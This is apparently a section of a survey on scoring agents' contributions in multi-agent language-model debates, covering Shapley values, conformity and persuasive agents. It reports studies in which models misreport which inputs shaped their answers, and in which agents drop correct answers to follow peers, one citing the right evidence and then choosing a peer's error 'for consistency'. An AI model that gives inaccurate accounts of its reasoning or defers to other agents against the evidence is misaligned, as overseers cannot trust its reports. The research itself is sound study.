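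### Tracing ideas through one transcript

Instead of predicting what a smaller group would do, Jiang and colleagues look for the parts of the transcript that the final output used. Their paper, from July 2026, calls the resulting scores semantic Shapley values. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the points for which the final output earns credit, and give each a weight. In their medical tests, a grading rubric supplies both.
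2. Have a language model trace each point back through the transcript, noting whether each agent introduced the content, repeated it or derived it from something earlier.
3. Record which agent performed each step. The steps form a support graph, in which a single step may combine several sources.
4. For each point, find the smallest sets of agents whose steps are enough to produce it.
5. Set a coalition's value to the total weight of the points it can produce, and calculate the Shapley values from that.

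If $\omega_k$ is the weight of point $k$, and $f_k(S)$ is 1 when coalition $S$ contains one of the sufficient sets for that point and 0 otherwise, the value in the last step is

$$v_G(S) = \sum_k \omega_k\, f_k(S).$$

The formula supplies a value for every coalition without any further runs.

In the paper's example, agent A supplies a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewrites B's evidence, D combines it with A's fact in a longer summary, and E uses B's evidence to write the one point that earns credit. The tracing may return two sets of agents that could have produced this point: B and E, or B, C and E. The method discards the larger set because it contains the smaller one. B and E are then both necessary, so each receives half the point's weight, and A, C and D receive nothing.

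If neither of two alternatives contains the other, both remain. In a medical example from the same paper, a diagnosis worth 10 points could come either from A and B together or from C alone. C receives 6.67 points, and A and B receive 1.67 each.

### How well the shares match

Jiang and colleagues compared these shares with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the experimenters then combined their answers. Averaged over the questions, Kendall's rank correlation with the exact values was 0.814 for these shares, 0.575 for leave-one-out and 0.479 for a language model that divided the credit in a single judgement. Kendall's correlation compares agents in pairs. Ignoring ties, 0.814 means that about nine pairs in ten were in the same order as under the exact values.

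The paper reports two savings, both relative to scoring every non-empty coalition:

| Agents | Scoring passes | Calls per question | Saving | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 instead of 7 | 13.7 instead of 95.9 | 85.7% | 0.814 |
| 4 | 1 instead of 15 | 13.8 instead of 207.0 | 93.3% | 0.665 |

The saving grows with the number of coalitions in the comparison, but the agreement was lower with four agents. The saving is 75% compared with leave-one-out, which takes four passes for three agents.

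The reference values also came from a language model, which judged whether each answer satisfied each rubric item. On 15 of the questions, 22% of the items had at least one coalition for which repeated judgements of the same text disagreed. Jiang and colleagues excluded unstable items from the main comparison, so the estimates may agree less closely with the reference values on an unfiltered rubric.

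Some of the errors involved overlapping answers, which are common in debates. In one case, agents A and B both diagnosed a skin infection, so either answer could earn the 7 points. The rubric asked for a statement that the symptoms "may indicate" the disease. The model that traced the content rejected B's answer for stating the diagnosis as a certainty, so A received all 7 points instead of 3.5.

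The individual links in the support graph were more reliable. For 160 of them, Jiang and colleagues removed the supposed source from an agent's context and had the agent write again. The content that depended on that source appeared in 2.1% of the new replies, compared with 96.0% after edits that kept the source. This shows that most of the links the method found were real, but it doesn't show how many it missed. Different tracing models often produced very different graphs, though their rankings of the agents correlated at 0.82 or more with those of the reference model.

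### Persuasion without new content

Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal ordinary Shapley values under certain conditions. Which agents take part must alone determine whether the output earns a point. The transcript must show everything that matters, and no message may mask an earlier one or have an effect that depends on message order. The medical test met these conditions by design because the agents worked separately.

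A debate usually doesn't meet them. In the train debate, A introduces the right answer, 190, and B repeats it. A's reply contains everything needed to produce 190, so a support graph would give A all the credit and B none. Yet B's switch made 190 the majority answer and may have persuaded C. Agents can be swayed by how many others hold an answer or how confident they seem, and neither adds content for the graph to trace.

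The transcript also doesn't show what each agent could have done alone. If B would have noticed the stop on a second look, $v(\{B\})$ is greater than zero, but the support graph sets it to zero because B's correct answer came after A's. The link tests don't rule out this error in debates, because Jiang and colleagues designed the tested workflows so that later agents couldn't easily reconstruct missing information.

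Harmful persuasion is even harder to represent. If an agent persuades the group to abandon the right answer, the final output may earn no points, so there is nothing to divide and the agent's share is zero, whereas leave-one-out would give it a negative score. An experimenter could assign a negative weight to the wrong answer, but the graph would still leave out an agent that only endorsed it.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar gap between content and control in their pipelines. In one medical workflow, the agent that chose the next steps received 22% of the semantic credit but accounted for 78% of the total score lost when the researchers removed agents one at a time. In another workflow, the last agent only merged and formatted the others' work and received a very low share of the credit, yet the score fell sharply when they corrupted its output.

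However, the contributions that supplied the most content often also had the most effect on the score. Across four kinds of task, the semantic values had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the score losses from removal and 0.87 with those from medium or strong corruption. These workflows had clear divisions of labour, whereas in a debate any agent may repeat another's argument. Tracing content is therefore probably better for finding where an argument came from than for measuring its effect on the vote.

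### Training models to report what they used

Another possibility is to ask each agent which messages its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues showed in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) that ordinary models are poor at this. They gave models a question and a piece of information pointing to a particular answer, and asked for a final line naming what the answer had relied on.

To check that line, they removed the information and sampled four new answers. They counted the information as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the information. They counted it as non-influential if the model hadn't originally given the suggested answer, or still gave it at least three times without the information. They left the remaining cases unscored.

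The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential information. Random guessing scores 0.50. When the information was a user's suggestion, eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1–31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

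Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models with a method called CREDIT. They kept each model's reasoning and answer, and replaced only the final line with a correct statement based on the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning helped much less, because the acknowledgement didn't carry over to the final line, where balanced accuracy stayed at 0.50.

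A simple rule that names the source whenever the answer matches it already scores 0.76 to 0.89, so the overall gain from training is smaller than it first appears. But the rule can't distinguish an agent that followed its peer from one that would have given the same answer anyway. The trained models often could, though Qwen3-8B still made errors in about one in six cases, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence.

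The training used four kinds of information, including another AI's answer, so the method is promising for debates. But the experiments used single questions, usually with one piece of information at a time. If A and B both send C the right answer, the removal test may label each message non-influential because the other remains. A model trained on those labels would learn to report that it relied on neither. To capture the messages' joint effect, the training labels would also have to come from runs with both removed.

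## How majority pressure and conformity appear in the scores

When agents copy one another, several of them may end a debate with an answer that only one of them worked out. Which agents get credit then depends on whether the experimenter counts the final votes or runs the debate again.

### Copying and being outvoted

In a version of the train question without randomness, A alone gives the right answer, 190. B and C answer 215, alone or as a pair. When A takes part, the others copy its answer, so all three final votes are for 190. A group with no agents scores 0.

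The least compute-intensive way to score this debate is to hold the three final votes fixed and give a coalition a value of 1 if it contains at least two correct votes. Removing any single vote leaves two correct ones, so every LOO score is 0. Each Shapley value is 1/3, because the second vote added raises the coalition's value from 0 to 1, and each agent is second in a third of the orders. A therefore gets the same score as the agents that copied it under both measures.

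In reruns of the debate, every group that includes A answers 190 and no other group does, so A scores 1 and the other agents score 0 under both measures.

In another version, B and C keep their answer of 215 when both are present, and A switches to it. If only one of them is present, A keeps its own answer and persuades that agent to adopt it. A alone, A with B, and A with C therefore score 1, while every other group, including the full group, scores 0.

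| Case | Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Final votes, LOO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | Final votes, Shapley | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Copying | Rerun, LOO or Shapley | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outvoted | Rerun, LOO | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Outvoted | Rerun, Shapley | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

A's LOO score is 0 in the outvoted case because the group is wrong with or without it. Dropping agents with a score of 0 would therefore remove the only one that can solve the problem. The Shapley value shows A's ability because it includes the smaller groups, in which A prevails. It also penalizes B and C less than LOO does, since each does harm only when it joins last.

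The exact numbers depend on how a pair settles a disagreement. If A and B both kept their answers and tossed a coin to choose between them, the LOO scores would be 0, −1/2 and −1/2, and the Shapley values would be 1/2, −1/4 and −1/4.

The experimenter can also hide a single message, B's reply, from A alone. A then no longer faces two opponents and keeps its answer of 190. B and C still vote for 215, so the group is still wrong. B's message had a large influence on A but contributed nothing to the group's accuracy.

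### Scoring a unanimous vote

Voting theory and the study of causation offer other ways to score votes. The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is the Shapley value applied to a voting rule. If voters join a group one at a time, a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter gives the group enough votes to win. With five equal voters and a majority of three, the third to join is always decisive, so each voter has an index of 1/5.

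Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility in 2004. If at least $k$ other votes would have to change before a given vote became decisive, the degree of responsibility of that vote is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In a unanimous vote of five, two others would have to switch sides to make the result 3–2. Each voter's responsibility is therefore 1/3, compared with a LOO score of 0.

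The table extends this to closer votes between two options. It gives the scores of the agents on the winning side, where three votes are always needed to win.

| Result | LOO | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5–0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

When a debate turns a 3–2 vote into a 5–0 vote, the group's answer stays the same, but the three original supporters lose credit under every measure. Their LOO scores drop from 1 to 0 because the two converts' votes now keep the answer in the majority if any one supporter is removed. Their degree of responsibility falls less sharply, but the five agents' values add up to 5/3, so they aren't shares of the credit.

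These measures also don't distinguish independent votes from copied ones. Five agents that each solved the problem on their own get the same scores as one that solved it and four that copied its answer. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter needs to know what each agent would have answered on its own.

### How many changes the peers cause

Hao and colleagues collected this information in their experiment with five copies of GPT-4o. Each agent reconsidered the question under three conditions, either alone, with only its peers' answers, or with its peers' answers and reasoning. It started again from its opening answer each time. The opening answers differed on 1,040 questions, which gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent and question.

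| | Answers changed | Individual accuracy | Majority vote, all 4,900 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Reconsidering alone | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

Individual accuracy rose by 9.0 points from the first row to the last, but agents that reconsidered alone achieved 5.3 of those points, so comparing only these two rows would overstate the debate's effect. The majority vote's entire gain of about 1.1 points also appeared without any peers. The full debate used 57% more tokens than reflection.

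Counting answer changes is just as misleading. Agents that saw their peers' answers switched in 2,436 cases. In 1,342 of these, the same agent had also switched when reconsidering alone, though not always to the same answer. In another 134, the agent switched to an answer that no peer held. The remaining 960 cases, about 40% of the total, are what Hao and colleagues call strict conformity, in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it.

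The 960 cases are 29.3% of the 3,277 in which the agent had kept its answer when alone. They include 349 corrections, 295 new errors and 316 moves from one wrong answer to another. The net gain is 54 correct answers, or about 1% of all cases. In another 487 cases, the agent switched to a peer's answer only when it could read the reasoning. New errors slightly outnumbered corrections in these cases, by 166 to 146.

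Peers can also keep an agent from switching. In 581 cases, an agent changed its answer when alone but kept it when shown the others' answers. The overall rate of change therefore rose by only 9.9 points, even though whether the agent switched differed between the two conditions in almost a third of cases.

Some of that disagreement is random. Hao and colleagues ran each condition once per case, and GPT-4o varies even at temperature zero. On GPQA-Diamond, a different set of questions, pairs of identical calls disagreed 22.4% of the time. A second reflection run would show how often agents that were stable in the first run switch to a peer's answer by chance. Subtracting that rate would give a better estimate of the peers' effect.

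The wording of the control's instruction also matters. On the same GPQA questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. With the milder instruction in the control, the experimenter would attribute more changes to peers, so the control should use the same instruction as the debate.

The size of the correction also varies between models. On MMLU-Pro questions where its copies disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% of its answers under reflection, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. When Qwen3-Plus saw its peers' answers, it changed 47.83%, even though it adopted peers' answers in some cases where it had kept its own under reflection. Comparing only the two rates would miss these cases and suggest that its peers had a negative influence.

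Rerunning the debate without one agent partly guards against this problem. If B and C debate without A for the same number of rounds, they have as many chances to notice their own mistakes, so A's LOO score doesn't include corrections they would have made anyway. A count of answer changes in the original transcript can include those corrections.

### When peers can correct an agent

An agent can copy the right answer only if one of its peers has it. Of the 1,811 agents in the GPT-4o experiment that were wrong and kept their answer under reflection, 49.2% had no correct peer and only 11.3% faced a correct majority.

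Support from peers also strongly affected whether an agent switched. The table covers agents that were stable under reflection, and every wrong agent in it had at least one correct peer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Right agents that became wrong: answers only / with reasoning | Wrong agents that became right: answers only / with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 68.4% / 95.9% | 60.1% / 75.8% |
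| 1 of 4 | 41.6% / 61.3% | 47.9% / 73.1% |
| 2 of 4 | 22.4% / 24.9% | 34.0% / 43.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 6.3% / 6.5% | 18.9% / 14.8% |

A correct agent facing four wrong peers nearly always gave in after reading their reasoning, though there were only 98 such cases. Agents adopted right answers more readily than wrong ones when both were averaged over the same distribution of peer support. The difference was 8.75 points when agents saw only answers and 8.33 points when they also saw reasoning. Whether the peers were correct therefore had some effect beyond how many of them agreed.

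For a more controlled test, Hao and colleagues selected 250 cases in which the agent was wrong and stable, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. In the starting condition, three peers gave the same wrong answer and the fourth gave a different wrong answer. They then replaced wrong answers with the correct one and recorded how often the agent ended up right.

| Correct peers | Agent's accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
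|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% | – |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% | 8.4 points |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% | 47.2 points |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% | 28.0 points |

The first correct peer made little difference against three others that agreed on a wrong answer. The second turned that majority into a tie. These figures come from selected cases in which peers gave answers without reasoning, so they don't predict the accuracy of an ordinary debate, but they show how much a peer's contribution depends on whether other peers agree with it.

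If a correct peer's LOO score is the drop in the agent's accuracy when a wrong peer replaces it, the score is 8.4 points for a single correct peer, 47.2 for each of two and 28.0 for each of three. Going from two correct peers to three lowers each peer's score, even though the agent's accuracy rises. The Shapley value would instead divide the total gain equally among the correct peers, because they are interchangeable. Each would receive 8.4 points with one correct peer, 27.8 with two and 27.9 with three.

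### Agreement on wrong answers

The individual changes studied so far can leave accuracy almost unchanged while making the group look much more certain. To measure this, Batra and colleagues ran three copies of each model and compared three rounds of debate with the opening vote and with three rounds of reflection. They included only questions with a reference answer and fixed options, and only groups whose answers they could read in every condition. Wrong unanimity is the share of questions on which all three agents end with the same wrong answer.

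| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| Splits of 2–1 that became unanimous and kept the initial majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

The accuracy gain for Llama is within the margin of error. Wrong unanimity rose for all three models, from 6.6% to 9.8% for Qwen and from 11.8% to 19.2% for Llama.

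Groups that started with a 2–1 split became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often in debate as under reflection. In most of these cases, the third agent joined the other two. This could happen because agents simply followed the majority, or because they weighed the arguments and the majority was usually right. The share of groups that kept the initial majority's answer helps to distinguish these explanations. For Qwen, this share was the same whether the group ended up right or wrong, and for Gemma it was nearly the same. For Llama, it was 64% when the group ended up right and 80% when it was wrong.

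Debate also reinforced existing errors. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended unanimously on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama under reflection.

Moving from a wrong 2–1 vote to a wrong 3–0 vote does not change accuracy, so LOO and Shapley values based on accuracy cannot detect it. To measure it, an experimenter can instead use a score $G$ that is 1 when the group is unanimously wrong and 0 otherwise. The same formulas then give each agent's contribution to false agreement, and a positive value means harm.

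### How many independent voters remain

Three agents correct one another's mistakes most effectively if they make those mistakes independently. Batra and colleagues estimate how much independence remains from $\rho$, the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}.$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's correctness has variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of agents has correlation $\rho$, the average of three agents has variance $\sigma^2(1+2\rho)/3$, the same as the average of $3/(1+2\rho)$ independent agents. The three agents count as three voters when $\rho = 0$, as one when $\rho = 1$, and as more than three when $\rho$ is negative.

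After twelve rounds of debate, the groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters left, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.90 to 0.97. After reflection, they had 1.70 to 2.10, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 to 0.38. Between 94% and 99% of the debating groups had become unanimous after the twelve rounds, compared with about 36% under reflection.

To see what this means for a vote, suppose that each agent is right 70% of the time. Three independent agents reach 78.4% by majority. Now suppose that with probability 0.9 all three share a single result, and otherwise they answer independently. Their correlation is 0.9, and their majority is right with probability

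$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.784 = 0.708.$$

After the agents have converged, a vote scores less than one point higher than a single agent's answer. The single agent's answer may be better than it was before the debate, so a low $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ doesn't mean that the group has become less accurate.

Correlation can also exist without conformity, because copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard. Over all questions with reference answers, three rounds of reflection left 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.07 for debate. The difference between the two conditions can be attributed to communication.

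Using different models doesn't remove shared errors either. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. The final vote split 2–1 on 39.1% of them, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits. Majority voting was right on 74.3% of all questions, and siding with the dissenter whenever it was right would have raised this to 84.3%.

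Such a dissenter would get no credit under frozen-vote scoring, because the correct answer never has two votes. The split is still useful, since it is a sign that the answer is uncertain. If the debate ended with every agent agreeing on the same wrong answer, that sign would be lost.

It is hard to know which dissenters to trust. When He and colleagues had a language model read the debates and overrule majorities, overall accuracy fell. They did better with a small classifier that used signs such as whether the dissenter had kept its position and offered new arguments. Of the classifier's reversals that changed whether the answer was right, 81.2% corrected a wrong answer. However, they chose a separate threshold for each dataset to maximise the net gain on the same questions they used to test the classifier, so it may do worse on new questions.

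### How much the size of the majority matters

Researchers can vary the majority directly by scripting the other agents. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and had one model answer last in a group of seven. Their conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone but incorrectly in the group.

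When all six peers gave a wrong answer, the rate was 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B, 24.4% for GPT-4o, 39.7% for Gemma2-27B and 95.3% for the small Qwen2-7B. There was no reflection control, so the rate also includes any answers that would have changed on a second attempt without peers.

The most striking result on majority size is the drop in Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 69.9% with a majority of six to 32.6% with a majority of three. In this test, the peers gave wrong answers in several earlier rounds and then gave the right answer to the final question. A model fails the test by rejecting an answer that it would have given alone and that its peers now support. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it looks more like distrust of a group with a poor record.

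Qwen2-72B showed the opposite pattern: its rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers broke with the majority. Weng and colleagues attribute these figures to a test in which the peers had earlier been right, but 30.0% matches their main result for the test in which the peers had earlier been wrong. Whichever test the figures come from, a dissenting peer doesn't always make a model more independent, though experiments on people might suggest it would.

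Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied majorities that formed during real exchanges. Their agents solved puzzles about characters who always lie, always tell the truth or may do either, and debated one character at a time. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. Those that began in a wrong majority corrected themselves in 34.4% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

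Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates to majority pressure. But these agents already held the wrong answer, so some may have kept it because they couldn't solve the puzzle. The weakest model had the lowest rate, which fits both explanations. Running the same agents without peers would show how much of the difference is due to pressure.

The study also found that groups rarely escaped a wrong majority, but that these escapes had the strongest positive association with a group's final accuracy, especially on larger puzzles. This supports treating the outvoted case as important, although groups with stronger agents may both escape more often and be more accurate for other reasons.

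Accuracy on the smallest puzzles rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it, by far the largest gain among these experiments. The agents first assigned all the roles at once, then examined them one by one, and a stronger model broke ties. Without a matched reflection run, we can't tell how much of the gain came from reading peers' messages.

### What an agent still represents after giving in

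An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have accepted it, or may only be repeating it. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for the difference inside four open models. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located, the model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the model had answered correctly, scripted peers all gave a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again.

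When the model began its new answer, the researchers read its intermediate layers with the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate entity was among the top 100 tokens and subtracted the figure for an unrelated entity. The table shows this difference for agents that gave in to three peers. In the columns marked "hidden", the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer.

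| Model | Gave in: answer visible | Gave in: hidden | Original entity: visible | Original entity: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When their earlier answers were hidden, all four models still represented the original entity while stating the majority's answer. They couldn't have copied it from the hidden answer, so they must have worked it out from the question. Ni and Zou note that this doesn't show that the model believes its original answer. In three models, agents that gave in when their earlier answer was visible also represented an entity associated with the peers' answer, such as a city in the country the peers named. This held for questions about birthplaces and universities but not for those about capitals, on which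 few agents gave in.

A further test suggests that the retained information can still affect the answer in some models. When the researchers strengthened the internal direction for the original entity, Qwen3.5-4B returned to the first word of its original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated entity. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. Gemma and Llama showed no such effect. This evidence is weaker than the main readings, which followed a preregistered plan, because the researchers chose the strength that worked best after seeing the results.

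These internal readings are also hard to use as votes. Ni and Zou let copies of each model debate freely, then compared a majority vote over the stated answers with one over the internal readings. In the first round of exchange, the vote over stated answers was at least as accurate for every model, for example 76% against 71% for Qwen3.5-4B. An agent that still represents its original premise may have been wrong from the start.

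For measuring influence, how often agents give in may matter more than the internal readings. Hiding one line of its own history raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%. A replayed debate that omits an agent's earlier answer could therefore make the peers look far more influential than they were in the original. The number of peers had a less regular effect. One peer rarely changed an answer, but Gemma gave in to three peers in 25% of cases and to five in only 8%.

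### Conformity as error and as evidence

Following a majority can be a sensible response to evidence. Suppose that three agents choose between two answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A answers 190, while B and C answer 215. The odds in favour of 215 are

$$\frac{(0.7/0.3)^2}{0.7/0.3} = \frac{0.7}{0.3},$$

so 215 has a 70% chance of being right and A should switch, even though on this particular question it would lose the right answer. If C has only copied B, there is one independent vote on each side and A has no reason to switch. Agents usually can't tell which situation they are in, particularly after the first round, when matching answers may already reflect earlier influence.

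Even when switching is sensible for A, it doesn't change the outcome of the vote, because 215 already has a majority. Suppose all three agents always adopt the majority's opening answer. Each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, but the group's accuracy was already 78.4%. This may help explain why Hao and colleagues saw individual accuracy rise without any improvement in the majority vote over reflection. This kind of conformity is useful when someone will consult only one of the agents afterwards, or when a group has to act on a single plan.

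Conformity does harm when a lone dissenter gives in but could have changed the others' minds in a later round, because the dissenter's evidence then drops out of the debate before any other agent has responded to it. Whether that loss outweighs the benefits of conformity depends on how often lone dissenters are right and how often they can persuade other agents.

The results for correct and incorrect peers give some support to the evidence-sharing view. In BenchForm, Llama3-70B corrected 35.9% of its errors when six peers gave the right answer, and abandoned 14.7% of its correct answers when six peers gave a wrong one. For Qwen2-72B, the figures were 56.1% and 28.9%. But models are probably less sure of their answers to the questions they get wrong, so they may be more likely to change those answers regardless of the quality of the peers' answers.

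Prompts that discourage conformity tend to suppress both harmful and beneficial switches. Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence on the 20% of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. It reduced harmful switches by 1.4 points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When they instead used the answer key to choose correct agents at high risk of giving in, the same approach raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Agents can't be chosen this way in a real debate, because there is no answer key to show which ones are right.

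Asking a model to check its own answer is no more dependable. In BenchForm, Weng and colleagues added this instruction to the test in which previously reliable peers all give a wrong answer. The conformity rate fell from 44.4% to 22.8% for Llama3-70B but rose from 30.5% to 45.0% for Qwen2-72B, which tended to switch to the majority's answer when it rechecked its own.

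## Agents that persuade the group of a wrong answer

One persuasive agent can mislead a group even without majority support. If the same agent also corrects many of the group's mistakes, its average contribution may still be positive.

### An average that hides harm

Suppose a group answers 65 of 100 questions correctly without agent P and 75 with it, so P's contribution to accuracy is +0.10. Adding P corrects 25 wrong answers but also makes 15 right answers wrong. An agent that corrected ten answers and made none wrong would get the same score.

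To show both effects, let $\Delta_x$ be the change in the group's expected score on question $x$ when P takes part. P's contribution is the average of $\Delta_x$ over all $n$ questions, and its harm is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max(0, -\Delta_x),$$

which is 0.15 here. Shapley values hide harm in the same way, because an agent's value over a set of questions is the average of its values on each one.

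If all answers matter equally, the group should keep P. If spoiling an answer does more than 25/15 (about 1.7) times as much harm as rescuing one does good, the group is better off without P.

Suppose the group also contains agents Q and R. The table shows what each agent changes when the other agents are all present.

| Agent | Rescued | Spoiled | One wrong answer to another | Contribution | Answers changed |
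|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25 | 15 | 5 | +0.10 | 45 |
| Q | 14 | 2 | 0 | +0.12 | 16 |
| R | 2 | 6 | 4 | −0.04 | 12 |

The agents rank Q, P, R by contribution, which is the number of rescued answers minus the number of spoiled ones. They rank P, Q, R by influence, which counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. They rank P, R, Q by spoiled answers alone. Someone who wants the highest accuracy would therefore remove R, while someone who wants to avoid losing correct answers would look at P first.

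Counting spoiled answers requires more runs than estimating P's average contribution. Suppose the group gets a question right 70% of the time whether or not P takes part. If the experimenter runs the debate once with P and once without, P has a 21% chance of appearing to rescue the answer and the same chance of appearing to spoil it. Over many questions, these false effects cancel out in P's average contribution but add up in the count of spoiled answers.

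### How often a message overturns a right answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted rescued and spoiled answers separately in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They studied a handoff between two agents, which is simpler than a debate. A sender passes its answer and reasoning to a receiver, which gives the final answer. There is no reply or vote, so the results describe the effect of a message on one receiver.

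In the main comparison, the receiver also had the documents or database description it needed to answer the question. The experimenters showed it the sender's message, replaced the message with a neutral placeholder, or reversed the message's conclusion. They tested five receivers on five benchmarks. BIRD tests writing database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and the other three (HotpotQA and sets drawn from MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA) contain questions that require combining several facts. The main sender was GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model.

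A question counted as solvable if the receiver answered it correctly in at least two of three runs without the message. Across the 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, the message overturned the correct answer in 297 of 2,667 solvable cases, or 11.1%. The rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 32% for Kimi-k2.6 on BIRD.

These rates include cases in which the sender was right, so they understate the danger of a wrong message. The sender was wrong on 61% of the BIRD questions but only 13% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions, which probably explains part of the range. In a separate test on solvable HotpotQA questions where the sender was wrong, GPT-4o-mini abandoned its right answer in 17 of 64 cases.

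The results on the 150 BIRD questions show how much the value of a message depends on the agent receiving it. All five receivers in the table had the same sender.

| Receiver | Right without the message | Rescued | Spoiled | Net effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 14 | 12 | +1.3 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 70 | 12 | 18 | −4.0 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 75 | 6 | 24 | −12.0 |
| GLM-5 | 87 | 4 | 23 | −12.7 |
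| Qwen3.6-plus | 96 | 9 | 16 | −4.7 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the net effect is small, but 26 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The other receivers could solve more questions alone, so they had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. A sender's contribution therefore depends on its receivers and can change sign when a stronger model replaces one of them. The result for DeepSeek-v3.2 on the MuSiQue questions resembles P's, with 28 answers corrected, 11 made wrong and a net gain of 10.5 points.

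### Copying the sender's mistake

Gong and colleagues examined 82 answers, nearly all from HotpotQA, that a message had changed from right to wrong. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver gave the same wrong answer as the sender. If the messages had only distracted the receivers, the new errors would have varied.

Reversing the conclusion provides a more direct test. The table gives accuracy on 200 HotpotQA questions, half of which the sender had answered wrongly.

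| Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| Right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |

In all 11 combinations tested, correcting a wrong conclusion raised accuracy and corrupting a right one lowered it. These edits also changed much of the reasoning. A stricter version changed only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the remaining reasoning still supported the right answer. GPT-4o-mini then switched to a wrong answer on 12 of 48 MuSiQue questions, DeepSeek-v3.2 on 13 of 51, and Kimi-k2.6 on only 3 of 49. On BIRD, the three models together switched once in 113 cases, so a conclusion without supporting reasoning seems to have much less influence on database queries.

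In a reflection control, the receiver went through the same two-step review with and without the message. On HotpotQA questions that the sender had answered wrongly, GPT-4o-mini was right only without the message on 34 and right only with it on 5. For DeepSeek-v3.2, the counts were 9 and 0. Kimi-k2.6 had 4 and 0, too few to rule out chance. A second attempt at the question therefore does not explain most of the accuracy lost after reading the message.

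In another version, the receiver wrote its own answer before reading the message, as it would in a debate, but this did not protect it from wrong messages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help either. In one trace, DeepSeek-v3.2 had to say which of two directors was from the US. It cited the evidence for the right one, remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", and then chose Wang "for consistency". Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek-v3.2 and Kimi-k2.6 and agreed that nearly all of them cited relevant evidence before following the sender's error. A transcript that shows an agent considering the facts is therefore only weak evidence that it acted on them.

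The prompt wording may have encouraged some of this behaviour. On several benchmarks, the template labelled the sender's answer "Initial Answer", which the receiver might treat as its own earlier draft. Models give extra weight to text labelled as their own, so a debate message clearly attributed to another agent might overturn fewer answers. However, the BIRD prompt attributed the draft to another agent and included a warning that it might be wrong, and BIRD still had the highest overturn rate.

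### What removing the message recovers

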